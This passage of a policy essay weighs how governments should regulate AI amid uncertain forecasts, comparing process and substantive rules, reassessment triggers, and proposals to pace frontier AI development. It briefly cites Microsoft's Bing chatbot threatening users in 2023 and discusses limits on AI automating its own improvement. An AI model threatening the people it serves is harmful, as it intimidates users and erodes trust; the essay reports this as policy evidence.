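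They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules for AI, including registering the most advanced models, letting third parties assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of the 15 by February 2025, and the European Union nine.

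They also give reasons to doubt that evidence will appear without such rules. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that could later be used against them in court. A run of successes also doesn't rule out a high risk. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, but a shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on every flight would have a 39% chance of completing nine missions.

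Casper and colleagues aim much of their criticism at a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others said that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues worry that such language can help companies that want to delay regulation, as calls for more research once helped the tobacco industry, though they acknowledge that supporters of evidence-based policy hold varied views.

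The two sides agree more than this suggests. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a later version of the argument, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) say that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to gather evidence faster. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments can help scientists to reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. Neither side wants drastic restrictions based on weak evidence, and both want more disclosure. They could still disagree about which rules are "highly committal". Casper and colleagues consider their 15 rules a light burden because large developers have already promised to do some of what the rules require, but a small company without a legal department might disagree.

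### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to construct scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan before they agree on its probability. In the same way, a government could plan for superhuman AI in 2028 without believing it is likely. Some preparations, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems, would be useful whether superhuman AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

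For other policies, they suggest triggers for reassessment. For example, a government that assumes long timelines should reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The kind of trigger should depend on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but better unemployment insurance takes years to set up, so governments have to build it beforehand.

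Triggers can also make the forecast matter less. Take the earlier measure, which costs 1 and removes a fifth of a loss of 100. A sceptic gives some trigger a 20% chance of occurring, and a believer gives it 60%. Both think the loss can happen only after the trigger, and would then follow in one case out of ten. The sceptic therefore puts the probability of the loss at 2% and the believer at 6%, so with a threshold of 5%, only the believer would pay for the measure today. But suppose a law makes the cost due only if the trigger occurs. If it does occur, both would expect the measure to save 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 at a cost of 1, so both should support the law now, even though they disagree about how likely the trigger is.

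Agreeing in advance on a trigger for a policy measure works only if officials recognise the trigger in time and the measure is still effective when it starts. Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because the right threshold is hard to specify in advance and people will dispute its meaning when AI crosses it. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, but none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. Yet if a trigger leads only to another discussion, companies and the public can't rely on it. A reasonable compromise would be an automatic pause for testing, with officials deciding on any longer restriction.

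The US government has already acted on assessments of existing models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about their use in cyberattacks. These decisions didn't require a forecast of superhuman AI. However, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating such models. Officials may have good reasons to keep some security tests secret, but without the framework, citizens can't examine the reasons for a restriction in the way Narayanan and Kapoor require.

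### The dispute over pacing AI development

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown so that work on preventing harm could keep up, adding that progress "will still seem fast". According to Karpf, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. A second essay followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises its principles for legislation:

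- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's
- a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing of the most advanced development

Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next major model by six weeks, to January. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones. OpenAI and Britain's prime minister backed pacing AI development too.

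The first three principles are process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2050 can support them, because they cost relatively little and would show whether it will arrive sooner. The last two limit what companies may do, so they need stronger grounds. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed provides some support, but a government would also need evidence that the faster pace of research is dangerous and that making companies wait would help.

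Waiting can do harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI is going to produce such cures, some patients will die during a 90-day delay who would otherwise have lived. The harm also depends on what counts as "significantly more capable". If only a rare leap qualifies, sceptics lose little by accepting the wait, but if every new model qualifies, the wait becomes a permanent slowdown.

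Critics object to different parts of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei compares METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is an argument for a stronger law than the one Amodei described in September, and it doesn't depend on any view about timelines. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

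Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing AI development can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe. If institutions determine how quickly AI affects the world, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, slowing development removes less of the danger, and the extra time helps little unless governments use it to strengthen those institutions.

The wait is worthwhile if r, the share of the loss it removes, is greater than C/(pL). With a cost of 1 and a loss of 100, the wait must remove at least 1.7% of the loss to satisfy someone who gives the loss a 60% chance, and at least 10% to satisfy someone who gives it a 10% chance. If one company waits and its rivals don't, or if nobody tests the model during those 90 days, r may be too close to zero for any forecast to justify the delay. Supporters of the wait could make their case to people with longer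 timelines by specifying which tests evaluators would run during it and which results would extend it.
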